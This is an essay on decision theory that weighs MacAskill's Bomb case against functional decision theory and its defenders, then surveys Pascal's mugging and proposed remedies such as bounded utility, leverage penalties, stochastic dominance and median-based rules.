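The Left policy is better ex ante if e × D is less than 100 × (1 − e), so D must be below about $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If he values his life at $10 million, the Left policy has an expected cost of 10^-17 dollars, so before the prediction he should much prefer it to paying $100. At that valuation, the Left policy would still be better even if the predictor were far less reliable, as long as she made fewer than about one mistake in 100,000 predictions.

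He might refuse to put any finite price on his life. The Left policy would then have an infinite expected cost, and Right would be better from both standpoints. But he could then never cross a road to collect $100, because the risk of dying while crossing a road is much higher than one in a trillion trillion.

The probability of the scene in Bomb depends on the agent's policy, unlike the probability of Omega's coin toss. Someone who would take Right finds a bomb in Left almost every time, while someone who would take Left finds one only once in a trillion trillion times. If the man initially thought he was equally likely to be either sort of person, seeing the bomb should convince him, at odds of about 10^24 to 1, that he will take Right.

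In the very rare case where a man sees the bomb and takes Left anyway, he dies and nobody gains anything. The predictor misjudged him long ago, and his choice can't correct her mistake. The policy would have saved him $100 in the branches where she judged him correctly, but he can see that he isn't in one of them. Ex ante evaluation still favors the policy because it multiplies D by 10^-24, although by the time he reaches for the box, the probability of dying if he takes it is 1.

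### Guaranteed Payoffs

Taking Left violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of the outcomes to choose the best one. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it, because people need expected utility theory only when they are uncertain and can otherwise simply compare the outcomes.

Some would object that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to his evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. If the man assigns probability p to the bomb being a dud, taking Left has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, which is less than $100 only if p is greater than 1 − 100/D. If D is $10 million, he would have to be more than 99.999 per cent sure.

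Defenders of FDT reply that the principle rules out too much. It forbids Parfit's hitchhiker to pay her driver, and it seems to forbid keeping any promise or treaty that has become inconvenient. One commenter on MacAskill's note describes a person who values honesty but doesn't want others to be able to tell when she is guilty. When she has committed no crime, she would do better to say so than to refuse to answer. But if she answers every time she is innocent, her silence at other times will reveal her guilt. She therefore refuses to answer even when the truth would help her.

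These examples show that people who always obey Guaranteed Payoffs miss some benefits that others get. But most people who keep promises or guard their privacy have to deal with others again, and the man in MacAskill's example doesn't.

### Judging the passengers after the crash

Another commenter, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group that developed FDT, compares MacAskill's argument to mocking people for boarding a plane that crashed. The commenter thinks we should judge the passengers by what they knew when they decided to fly. Demski similarly compares the argument to that of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that the bet was irrational.

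The passengers had boarded and the gambler had placed his bet before their bad luck, whereas the man in Bomb still has to choose after his. He is more like a passenger who can see from the gate that the wing is on fire, and who boards because people with his policy on flying nearly always arrive safely. The gambler's case would be closer if the casino let players take back their stakes after the dice land, but turned away anyone it expected to do so. Players would then want to be the kind of people who leave a losing stake on the table, but that doesn't settle whether someone who has lost should leave it there.

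Demski's main argument is that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a well-specified way to put agents into it predictably, which he calls its "construction". In Bomb, the construction consists of the predictor, her method and her error rate. If a trillion trillion people who would take Left went through it, about one would burn to death and the others would each save $100. Demski judges choices by their expected utility under the prior, a standard he calls *prior-optimality*. By that standard, Left is the right choice, and CDT and EDT fail.

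He accepts that FDT would treat the case very differently if it contained only a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor, whereas CDT and EDT would treat the two cases alike. He also argues that Leonard Savage's framework, a standard foundation for expected utility theory, supports him. A description of the choice as it stands now, with a bomb in one box, fits the framework but omits the predictor. If the description includes her and starts from the probabilities before her prediction, maximising expected utility favours Left.

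The demand for a construction makes sense for anyone comparing decision rules, because a rule affects which situations its followers end up in. It is less convincing as advice to the man in front of the boxes, because knowing how he came to be there doesn't change what either box will do to him. MacAskill also doubts that a theory should get credit for how well an agent does in possible worlds other than her own. He notes that CDT and EDT could pass that test too, given a suitable choice of worlds.

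A third commenter suspects that people react badly to Bomb because they don't handle tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes well. The commenter expects that most people wouldn't press a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. Yet driving a car forward by the width of an atom is more dangerous, at a rate of about one death per 100 million miles.

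The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The Left policy is then better ex ante if the predictor is wrong less than once in 11 times, and someone who sees the fine and takes it anyway is $900 worse off than if he had paid the $100. This is less shocking than burning to death, but he still gets nothing for the extra money. A bias about tiny risks might explain why people are reluctant to adopt the Left policy, but it doesn't explain why they object to taking a bomb they can see, since the risk is no longer tiny.

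### Good dispositions and bad acts

MacAskill can agree that it is good to be someone who would take Left, since he denies that a good disposition has to lead to good acts. He compares this to chess. A player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, the standard for whether an act is right can differ from the procedure that helps an agent do well. If FDT is advice about procedures, it isn't competing with CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly.

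His own version of CDT applies to dispositions as well as acts. On this version, the best disposition before the prediction is to take Left, but the best act in front of the bomb is to take Right. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases because it suggests that the same thing is both rational and irrational. He prefers to say that an irrational act results from a rational disposition.

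Demski replies that MacAskill's method can also assess the output of the man's algorithm given the inputs in Bomb. If changing this output would also change what the same algorithm did in the predictor's simulation, even a causal assessment should favour the output "Left". MacAskill would then have to approve of Left as an output and condemn it as an act, although both are the same movement of the man's hand. Demski thinks that the levels should agree: the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should consist of the best acts.

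It isn't clear why an assessment of the output and an assessment of the act must agree. Only the first includes the output's effect on a simulation that ended long ago. Similarly, drivers are right to develop a reflex to brake when something runs into the road, even though braking is occasionally a mistake because it causes a crash that they could have avoided by not braking.

The man can't escape by adopting the good disposition and dropping it when he sees the bomb. The predictor would have foreseen this and predicted Right.

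Schwarz made a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post from 2018, the year before Bomb appeared. He had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and the post gives his reasons. In his example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again. FDT advises the victim to refuse, because people who would refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the victim is already being blackmailed, so it is too late to avoid the threat.

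He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares find it just as irrational to pay and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. His question about how to measure success is harder to dismiss. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. Over a whole lifetime, though, people who would refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. An engineer designing an agent would care about lifetime results, but she wouldn't need FDT to get good ones. She could build a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in, so that refusing would be its best act as well as its best policy.

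In another of Schwarz's examples, FDT can't be defended on the grounds that its policy almost never hurts anyone. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

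A follower of CDT with the same father would have no children and a much better life. A defender of FDT here has to count the man's own existence as something his decision helps to secure, although he already exists when he decides.

### What the simulated man saw

The calculation for Bomb assumed that the simulated man saw a bomb in Left. MacAskill's description doesn't specify whether he did, and Wei Dai explains why this matters in a comment on the note.

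Suppose the simulated man saw an empty Left box. He would take Left, so the predictor would leave the real Left box empty. If the real man finds a bomb there, he knows that she has made one of her extremely rare mistakes, and he should take Right. Under UDT he should also take Right, because the best policy is to take Left when the Left box is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. This policy has an expected cost of only 10^-22 dollars. On this reading, Bomb is no objection to UDT.

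Suppose instead that the simulated man saw a bomb. He and the real man then have the same experience, so neither can tell which of them he is. Dai considers a man who cares only about himself, whether he is the real man or the simulation. If he is the simulation, he will stop existing once he chooses, so his choice makes no difference to him. If he is real, taking Left will kill him. He therefore has good reason to take Right.

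UDT can't give him this advice because it assigns utility to complete histories of the world, without marking which person in the history is "me". In effect, it requires agents to be altruistic towards their copies. Dai thinks this is a problem for applying UDT to people, who plausibly have such selfish values. He sees no similar problem for AI systems, since it doesn't seem sensible to give them selfish values.

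Another commenter objected that even a selfish man would want to bind himself to Left before opening his eyes. Dai answered that the man hasn't bound himself and that, given his values, it is rational for him to take Right. Dai didn't know how to rebut this argument without showing that the values were wrong, and the other commenter agreed. This is a significant concession from the person who proposed UDT. It means the ex ante argument for Left depends on what the man cares about as well as on probabilities.

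A 2025 post, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, defends FDT by appealing to the same uncertainty. In its first example, Omega gives a woman a pill and puts her to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, chosen by a coin toss. The pill makes her forget which room it is. When she wakes up, Omega offers her a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, the same odds and payoffs as in counterfactual mugging. She should take it because she can't know how the coin landed, and it would be pointless to ask what she should do if it landed tails for the same reason. The post argues that MacAskill makes the same mistake when he describes the man as knowing that he will burn when he takes Left. For all the man knows, he is the simulation, and if so, taking Left ensures that the real Left box is empty.

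This should reassure him most if he already expects to take Left. Suppose he cares about the real man and thinks he is equally likely to be any of the people who see what he sees. If he would take Left, the simulation sees a bomb every time and the real man almost never does, so he is almost certainly the simulation. If he would take Right, both of them see a bomb, and he has about an even chance of being real. So if he expects to take Right, switching to Left would carry about a one-in-two risk of burning to death.

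It also depends on how the predictor works. A commenter on the 2025 post imagines that the predictor deduced the man's choice by studying his brain, without simulating him. FDT still seems to recommend Left, because his decision procedure still determines the prediction, but he no longer has any particular reason to think he might be a simulation. One could insist that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious, but the case for Left would then depend on a controversial claim about minds.

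The predictor's note also complicates the problem. The man might find no note, a note saying she predicted Left, or a note saying she predicted Right. A policy assigns a box to each case, so he has eight policies to choose from. One is to take the opposite box from the one the note says she predicted. If the predictor always left such a man an honest note about his actual choice, she would always be wrong, which contradicts her error rate. One commenter worked out a version in which the chance of a note doesn't depend on her prediction. The best policy in that version is to take Left if there is no note and Right if a note says there is a bomb.

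The same commenter points out that Right is the better policy if the man has even slight doubt about the set-up. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that Left would contain a bomb whatever he was disposed to do. If he values his life at $10 million, the Left policy has an expected cost of about $1,000, so Right is better even ex ante. The ex ante and ex post evaluations differ in Bomb only because MacAskill stipulates that the man has no such doubts.

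### Cutting off a leg thirty years later

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed MacAskill's attack in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Some defenders of FDT had objected that it was unfair to say the man burns to death "for no benefit", because he benefits from having a decision procedure that takes Left. The blogger replied that the description is accurate because, when the man chooses, he knows everything that will follow from taking Left, and none of it is good for him.

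The post also rejects the idea that he might be the simulation. One can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so that anyone who is conscious knows he is real. And if the simulation were conscious and self-interested, it wouldn't care what happened to the man outside.

The post adds its own case, in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9 per cent of the time simulates each sleeper to find out whether, thirty years after waking, they would painfully cut off one of their legs for no benefit. She wakes only those she predicts would. According to FDT, a woman who has been awake for thirty years should now cut off her leg.

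If waking up has value W and losing the leg does harm L, someone who would cut off the leg has an expected value of 0.999 × (W − L), and someone who wouldn't has an expected value of 0.001 × W. Cutting is therefore the better policy ex ante unless losing a leg is nearly as bad as never waking up.

This challenge differs from Bomb because a follower of the Left policy almost never has to burn, whereas nearly everyone with the policy of cutting wakes up and loses a leg. But the woman has had thirty years of life that she would probably have missed without her disposition, while the man who burns got nothing from his. She is like Parfit's hitchhiker, except that she has to give up much more, and much later. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker must pay because being someone who pays saved her life should explain why the woman may keep her leg.

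Bentham's Bulldog thinks she may, because it can be useful to have a disposition that leads to irrational acts. On this view, as on Parfit's, the hitchhiker's payment is irrational too.

### Treating the predictor as an opponent

The same post argues that FDT's recommendations aren't well defined. To assess Left, a follower of FDT has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and then work out how this would affect other functions. The predictor's model of the man is unlikely to be an exact copy of his algorithm, so it isn't obvious that her result would change with his. Schwarz had raised the related difficulty that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so supposing one would let the man conclude both that there is a bomb in Left and that there isn't.

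A reply from July 2026 proposes a "pragmatic FDT" that avoids impossible suppositions. The agent first works out which act CDT recommends. He then looks for processes elsewhere that match his own decision procedure, using ordinary evidence such as shared computer code, a predictor's track record or tests in which he tries to make the two diverge. For each match, he finds the policy that would be best if the other process followed his, and allows for the probability that it won't. He follows this policy if it has a higher expected value than the CDT act, and otherwise follows CDT.

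Under this procedure, the man in Bomb should take Left only if he is very confident that the predictor's reasoning matches his own. If he assigns probability m to the match, the expected cost of taking Left is roughly (1 − m) × D. With D at $10 million, m must be above 99.999 per cent. In MacAskill's description, he is that confident, so he would still burn. It is hard to imagine anyone being so sure about a real predictor.

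The reply also distinguishes predictors who forecast what will happen from predictors who forecast what someone would do in a situation that may never arise. A predictor who leaves an informative note about the bomb must be the second kind, because she has to work out how the man would respond to the note before she decides whether to leave it. She is in effect another player in a game, so the reply compares Bomb to a ransomware attack. A criminal can lock a company's files, and the company can either pay $100 to recover them or refuse and suffer a large loss. A refusal would also hurt the criminal, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company with a policy of refusing is therefore almost always safe, and the policy fails only if the criminal misjudges the company and attacks, in which case it suffers the large loss.

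This makes the Left policy look more familiar, but partly because it adds things that Bomb leaves out. The criminal has a reason to leave refusers alone, while MacAskill gives his predictor no motive. A company that refuses to pay may also discourage other criminals, but in Bomb there is nobody else left in the universe to discourage. Game theory doesn't clearly favour refusing either. Subgame perfection, discussed earlier, requires the company to do whatever is best for it once its files are locked, which is to pay. The reply acknowledges that game theorists have long disagreed about whether to honour commitments that are no longer beneficial, and expresses doubt that the word "rational" can settle the matter.

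### Loyalty to an earlier plan

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes to stop calling such acts rational. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how people should make their future selves act irrationally. Schmied invites readers to make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. Someone who makes it will act as FDT recommends without having to believe that he can change the past or that burning to death is rational.

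Schmied applies this to a tidier version of MacAskill's case called Bomb*. Both boxes are transparent. Right contains a glitter bomb that will take the man hours to clean up, which is probably worse than a $100 fee for someone with nothing left to buy. Omega, now dead, predicted which box he would take if he saw a live bomb in Left, and put one there only if it predicted Right. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion times in exactly this situation.

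Bomb* specifies what Omega was predicting, so nobody can avoid the conflict by supposing that Omega predicted the man's response to an empty box. The case also has no note to contradict and doesn't mention a simulation that the man might be. Before the prediction, he must still choose between almost certainly spending hours cleaning and taking a tiny chance of burning to death. Unless he thinks death is more than a trillion trillion times worse than the cleaning, he should commit to Left.

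Schmied imagines a man who made the great commitment and now sees the bomb. He works out what his past self would have wanted, weeps, and reaches for the glitter bomb, but he can't bring himself to betray that past self. He takes Left and burns to death. Schmied thinks it is an open empirical question whether real people could keep a commitment that would kill them.

On this proposal, commitment theorists and MacAskill can agree that it was good to be someone who would take Left, but irrational to take it. They can still disagree about an agent who had no relevant disposition or plan. Schmied thinks MacAskill's view fails in counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin if the agent never thought about such cases before learning the result. MacAskill would assess her disposition by what she knows now, and a disposition to pay no longer benefits her. Commitment theorists would instead consider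 which commitment would have been good for her to make before she knew.

But someone who first hears of the great commitment when the bomb is already in front of him gains nothing by making it. Even an earlier commitment can't improve Omega's prediction if Omega had already made it. Schmied replies that almost nobody has to worry about this, because no one has yet predicted people closely enough for it to matter. That is a good reason to expect no harm from committing late, but it also suggests that people have little to gain by committing at all.

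The commitment could also make an exception for a certain and visible death. Someone who made this exception would have to do some cleaning if he ever met a predictor like Omega, but would survive if he met a fraud with a real bomb. For people in the actual world, meeting the fraud seems at least as likely as meeting the predictor.

*Decision theory and metaphysics*, a series of posts, starts from commitment theory, which Schmied doesn't regard as the final answer. The series argues that the full theory depends on metaphysical claims and that those claims are true. Someone who rejects them can still make the great commitment, but when he sees the bomb, his only reason to take Left will be loyalty to his past self.

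## Pascal's mugging: when one improbable branch decides the whole sum

The ex ante case for taking the bomb depends on multiplying the badness of a horrible death by its probability, 10^-24, so that it barely affects the expected value. But if the stakes are large enough, an equally improbable outcome can contribute more to the expected value than all the other outcomes combined.

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the blog post that gave the problem its name, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and a fourth arrow repeats the step that led from two arrows to three. The stranger is almost certainly lying.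 But even if 3^^^^3 were multiplied by a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1, the product would still be practically 3^^^^3.

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a promise and used smaller numbers. His Mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Blaise Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the Mugger will keep his word. The Mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, and Pascal replies that he trusts this offer much less because he doubts the Mugger has 20,000 livres.

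The Mugger then says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal maximises expected utility and values every happy day equally, however many he has already had. He puts the probability that the Mugger has such powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair exchange, and the Mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain from paying is

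10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal can find no mistake in this and hands over the wallet.

He uses the same rule as the man in Bomb, for whom Left was the better policy ex ante. If the bomb would also have killed 10^30 other people, each with a life worth $10 million, the expected cost of the Left policy would be about $10 trillion, and he should pay the $100. The difference in stakes alone explains why the improbable branch determines the better policy in one case but not the other.

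Unlike Pascal, the man in Bomb is already in the improbable branch, which is why ex ante and interim evaluation disagree about what he should do. Pascal just can't yet rule the improbable branch out. Nobody has rewarded or punished him for what he would do in some other situation, so the proof from the first section applies, and the policy of paying is best ex ante exactly when paying is best now. The policy will almost certainly look bad only in ex post evaluation, when he wakes up the next day without his wallet. Updating on what he knows therefore doesn't give him a reason to refuse, and to avoid paying he has to change his probabilities, his values or his decision rule.

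### Why the promise outruns the doubt

Pascal gives a good answer early in the conversation, when he says that he trusts larger promises less. In *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom, Baumann (2009) points out that the Mugger never objects to this reasoning. He avoids it by asking Pascal in advance for a single probability that covers every promise he might make.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a Pascal who refuses to give one. He says instead that the probability of receiving x days of bliss, if the Mugger promises x days, is

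1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

If the Mugger promises x days, x times the probability that he delivers them is always less than a millionth of a day, so no promise is worth Pascal's wallet. Before hearing the offer, Pascal also needs a probability that the Mugger will promise x days, and he guesses 1/2^x. The expected value of the deal, summed over every possible offer, is only billionths of a day.

The Mugger then introduces his Boss. If he was going to promise x days, she arranges for 2^x others like him to silently promise the same. The 2^x promises cancel Pascal's 1/2^x, so each offer contributes x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)) to the sum. This rises towards a millionth of a day as x increases, and there are infinitely many possible offers, so the total is infinite. Pascal objects that the story about the other muggers has perhaps one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but an infinite total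 divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite. He can make the sum small again by choosing a probability that falls exponentially with x, but he admits that he would choose it only to keep his wallet.

It is also hard to argue that the probability falls as fast as the promise grows, because one hypothesis covers all the promises. Suppose there is some small chance that the stranger can and will do whatever he says, in which case he will deliver a trillion days as reliably as ten. Hearing a larger number should then lower Pascal's trust only to the extent that liars are more likely than honest beings to name it. To keep the expected value down, the ratio of these two likelihoods would have to grow at least as fast as the promise. It is hard to see why it would, since a liar who wants five dollars has no particular reason to prefer 3^^^^3 to 3^^^3.

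Yudkowsky's version raises the same problem for a general theory of probability. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of about 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol (10^100) lives. One can reply that fully describing him and his powers would take more than 332 bits, and since 2^-332 is about 10^-100, the offer is worth less than one life. If he offers a googolplex (10^googol) instead, the same reply works only if the description is longer than a googol bits, but specifying a googolplex takes only a few more bits than specifying a googol.

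The payoff can therefore grow far faster than the prior shrinks. Yudkowsky has since complained that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show this, because he would put the chance that a random stranger controls the world below one in 10^18. He also doesn't think it helps that paying might kill as many people as it saves. Unless the probabilities of those two outcomes are exactly equal, their difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 still determines whether paying has the higher expected value.

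The problem can also arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants Pascal to buy him a pint, and appeals to plausible facts about the distant future and the minute chance that everyday acts will affect it. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, raises the problem for people choosing a career or a charity. He cites Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. A project with a 10^-30 chance of securing that future would have an expected value of 10^22 lives, so on this reasoning it should take precedence over any public health programme.

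### When the sum has no value at all

Pascal considers one far-fetched hypothesis, but an agent who wants to be consistent should consider all of them, and the expected-value sum may then not converge. Suppose an act has a probability of 1/2 of gaining 2, 1/4 of losing 4, 1/8 of gaining 8, 1/16 of losing 16, and so on. The terms of the sum are +1, −1, +1, −1, and so on, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever and the act has no expected value.

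Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that a broad class of agents have this problem. He models the world as an unknown rule that turns each input the agent might try into an output, which the agent values. The agent gives some positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far. These probabilities can be small, but each must have a positive lower bound that a computer can calculate. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, then the expected utility of every input it hasn't tried is undefined.

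The proof uses hypotheses whose payoffs grow faster than any computable penalty. If all computer programs are listed in order, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. No computable function F can stay above B everywhere. If one did, a program could look up its own position p in the list and produce F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), so F would not be above B at p. B therefore overtakes every computable function again and again.

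De Blanc then converts each of these record-breaking programs into a hypothesis about the world under which the utility of the agent's next input has an absolute value of at least B(n). The hypothesis has a prior probability of at least 1/q(n), where q is computable. Since B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, infinitely many terms in the sum have an absolute value of at least 1. An infinite sum converges only if its terms shrink towards zero, so this sum does not converge.

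*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to policies. The agent now acts and observes repeatedly, and its utility depends on the complete sequence of its observations. Suppose that, for any number, a computer program can find a finite series of observations that guarantees a utility above that number. Then every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find, for any number, observations that guarantee a utility below it, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

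This difficulty arises even before a mugger makes any claim, and it is more basic for ex ante evaluation than Bomb, because the formula for V(π) no longer gives the agent values to compare. Interim evaluation has the same problem, since the theorem holds after any finite series of observations. Comparing two acts branch by branch and adding up the differences would also fail, because of similar hypotheses in which one act leads to the enormous payoff and the other leads to nothing.

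De Blanc assumes that the agent values only its own observations, which he acknowledges is odd. Such an agent is like a person who cares about how her family looks to her, but not about her family. He thinks the proof might extend to some other kinds of value. An agent could escape the theorem by ruling out some computable worlds altogether, or by having certain kinds of values that no computer could calculate, but he suggests that the simplest remedy may be to limit utility.

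### A ceiling on value

Such a limit changes Pascal's values but not his probabilities or his rule. If no outcome can be worth more than M, a branch with probability p adds at most p × M to the sum. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum has a definite value. If M is 10^15 happy days, the Mugger's offer is worth at most a tenth of a day to Pascal, whatever the Mugger promises, but if M is 10^18, Pascal should still pay.

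A ceiling on utility is less ad hoc than it first appears, because there is an argument for it that doesn't depend on Pascal's mugging. According to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that if utility is unbounded, then for any probability above zero, however small, there must be some prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that probability of winning it, and otherwise die. Hardly anyone would accept this gamble at a small enough probability, whatever the prize. So if utility is supposed to represent what people prefer, most people's utility is bounded.

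The argument is weaker for someone who cares about other people. Suppose she values the first ten billion lives she saves at half the maximum, the next ten billion at a quarter, and so on. Once she has saved a hundred billion, she values the next ten billion at about a thousandth of the first, although those people have just as much to lose. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay by Gwern, imagines an immortal agent that can value at most 20 billion units of pleasure. After reaching this total, it would sit still and starve, because nothing it did could make things better. An agent whose gains shrink gradually would always have some reason to act, but that reason would keep getting weaker.

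Another difficulty raised in the essay is how to choose the limit. If it is too high, the agent remains open to mugging, and if it is too low, the agent stops caring while there is still a lot to do. If an agent's mission is to reduce human suffering, humanity may outgrow whatever limit its designers chose.

### A lower prior for large effects

An agent can also assign enormous outcomes a lower probability, rather than a lower value. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reports that the economist Robin Hanson suggested this in response to Yudkowsky's post. If the fate of X people depends on one person's decision, very few of those people can be in the position to decide. Before considering any evidence about its situation, an agent should therefore assign a probability of only about 1/X to being in that position. Multiplying 1/X by X lives gives one life, however large X is, so the Mugger gains nothing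 by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky calls this adjustment a *leverage penalty*.

Gwern objects in an essay that the penalty would make people absurdly pessimistic about ordinary projects. If a trillion people over the coming millennia would benefit from a solution to global warming, the penalty implies a prior of about one in a trillion that humanity can do anything about it. Yudkowsky answers that evidence can easily overcome a prior this small. He supposes that about 100 billion humans will turn out to have decided the fate of 10^80 future lives, which gives a prior of roughly 10^-68 for being one of them. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes send the brain something like a million bits every second.

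He has a different objection, which concerns much larger numbers. Suppose the Mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, and the woman he has stopped puts the chance of this at one in a googolplex. The Mugger then tears open the sky and shows her the machine that runs the world. She must still refuse to believe him, because she would need about a googol bits of evidence, more than any human brain could take in. A few days later, a colleague brings her some simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. If they are true, humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people, so she has to reject the equations too, however well they fit the observations.

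She might still act sensibly. If a hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the Mugger is honest, she should raise her probability that he is honest from 1/X to a billion divided by X. Paying him the five dollars then has an expected value of a billion lives, so she pays. The amount she would pay depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise, which seems right. But she pays while still practically certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, though less stupid than ignoring the hole in the sky.

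He still kept the penalty, because he had no better idea, and combined it with Solomonoff's penalty for complexity. A penalty of exactly 1/X would not be enough by itself. The hypothesis that she can save X people would add one life to the sum, the hypothesis that she can save X + 1 people would add another, and so on, so the total would again be infinite.

As stated, the penalty doesn't protect Bostrom's Pascal, because the Mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. One could count days instead of people, and argue that a day on which someone decides the fate of 10^18 other days must be very rare. This seems in the spirit of Hanson's idea, but it would also make it hard for anyone to believe they had found a way to live for a very long time.

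*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* considers a blunter change to the prior, which is to be extremely confident that anyone who makes such claims is lying or mistaken. The post describes this as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet, but accepts that a prior which falls with the size of the stakes would still favour some long shots. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that would take a lot of computing power to simulate, as 3^^^^3 people would. But a universe full of galaxies also takes more computing power to simulate than a painted backdrop with tiny lights on it, so the same penalty would wrongly count against the galaxies being real.

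A prior is supposed to describe how the world might be, so it is strange to lower the probability of a hypothesis because believing it would cost us money. Hanson at least offers a reason unrelated to money, which is that few people can be in a position to affect many. The other proposals seem to have little to recommend them except the decisions they produce.

### Replacing the expected-value rule

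An agent could also keep her beliefs and values but stop ranking options by their average payoff. Tarsney proposes a rule based on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching at least one. Under this rule, a rational agent must never choose a dominated option but may choose any other.

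Paying the Mugger doesn't dominate refusing, because refusing gives a better chance of not losing a day. But the rule by itself is too permissive, because it would also let her turn down an even chance of gaining three happy days or losing one, simply because she might lose.

Tarsney's idea is that she never faces such a gamble in isolation. If she cares about how much value there is in the whole world, the result of her choice is added to a background total about which she is very unsure. Let β be the probability density of that total. If an option yields v₁ with probability p₁, v₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the density of her overall payoff is

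p₁ × β(x − v₁) + p₂ × β(x − v₂) + …

Tarsney argues that an option with a higher expected value dominates its rival if there is enough background uncertainty, but that this takes much more uncertainty when the advantage depends on a tiny probability of an extreme payoff.

For example, suppose the background total is equally likely to be above or below some middle value, and the chance that it lies more than a given distance from that value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every s days added to the distance. If s is two days, the even gamble already dominates doing nothing, so she must accept it.

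If she accepts the Mugger's offer, she loses a day, which raises her chance of falling below any given very low total by a fraction of about 1/s. His gift can lower that chance by at most a fraction p, the probability that he is honest. Accepting can therefore dominate only if s is at least 1/p, which is 10 quadrillion days. A larger promise makes no difference, since even an infinite gift would arrive only with probability p.

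This result is attractive because it separates ordinary risks from muggings without an arbitrary threshold. But someone who cares about everyone who will ever live could easily be unsure about the total by ten quadrillion days, which is about 340 billion lifetimes of 80 years. She would then have to pay Bostrom's Mugger, though not a mugger whose story she found sufficiently less plausible. And when paying doesn't dominate, the rule permits her to keep her money but doesn't require it.

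The rule also makes her obligations depend on how much she knows about distant places that her choice can't affect, which Tarsney admits sounds implausible at first. Suppose her uncertainty about the background total requires her to accept the even gamble today, but she will learn the exact total tomorrow. Whatever she learns, the gamble will no longer dominate, and she will be free to refuse it. Her ex ante and interim verdicts can thus differ even when no predictor is involved. The proof that they agree doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that she was adding up expected values.

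Another option is to judge an action by its median result, the middle one when the possible results are ranked by size and weighted by probability. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for agents who are unsure which moral theory is right. In its example, a firefighting robot has 99 per cent confidence in a utilitarian theory, which rates entering the left-hand room at −1 and the right-hand room at −2. It has 1 per cent confidence in a theory of absolute duties, which rates them at −10,000 and −1,000. The probability-weighted averages are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes right because of the theory it considers very unlikely. If it compares the medians instead, which are −1 and −2, it goes left.

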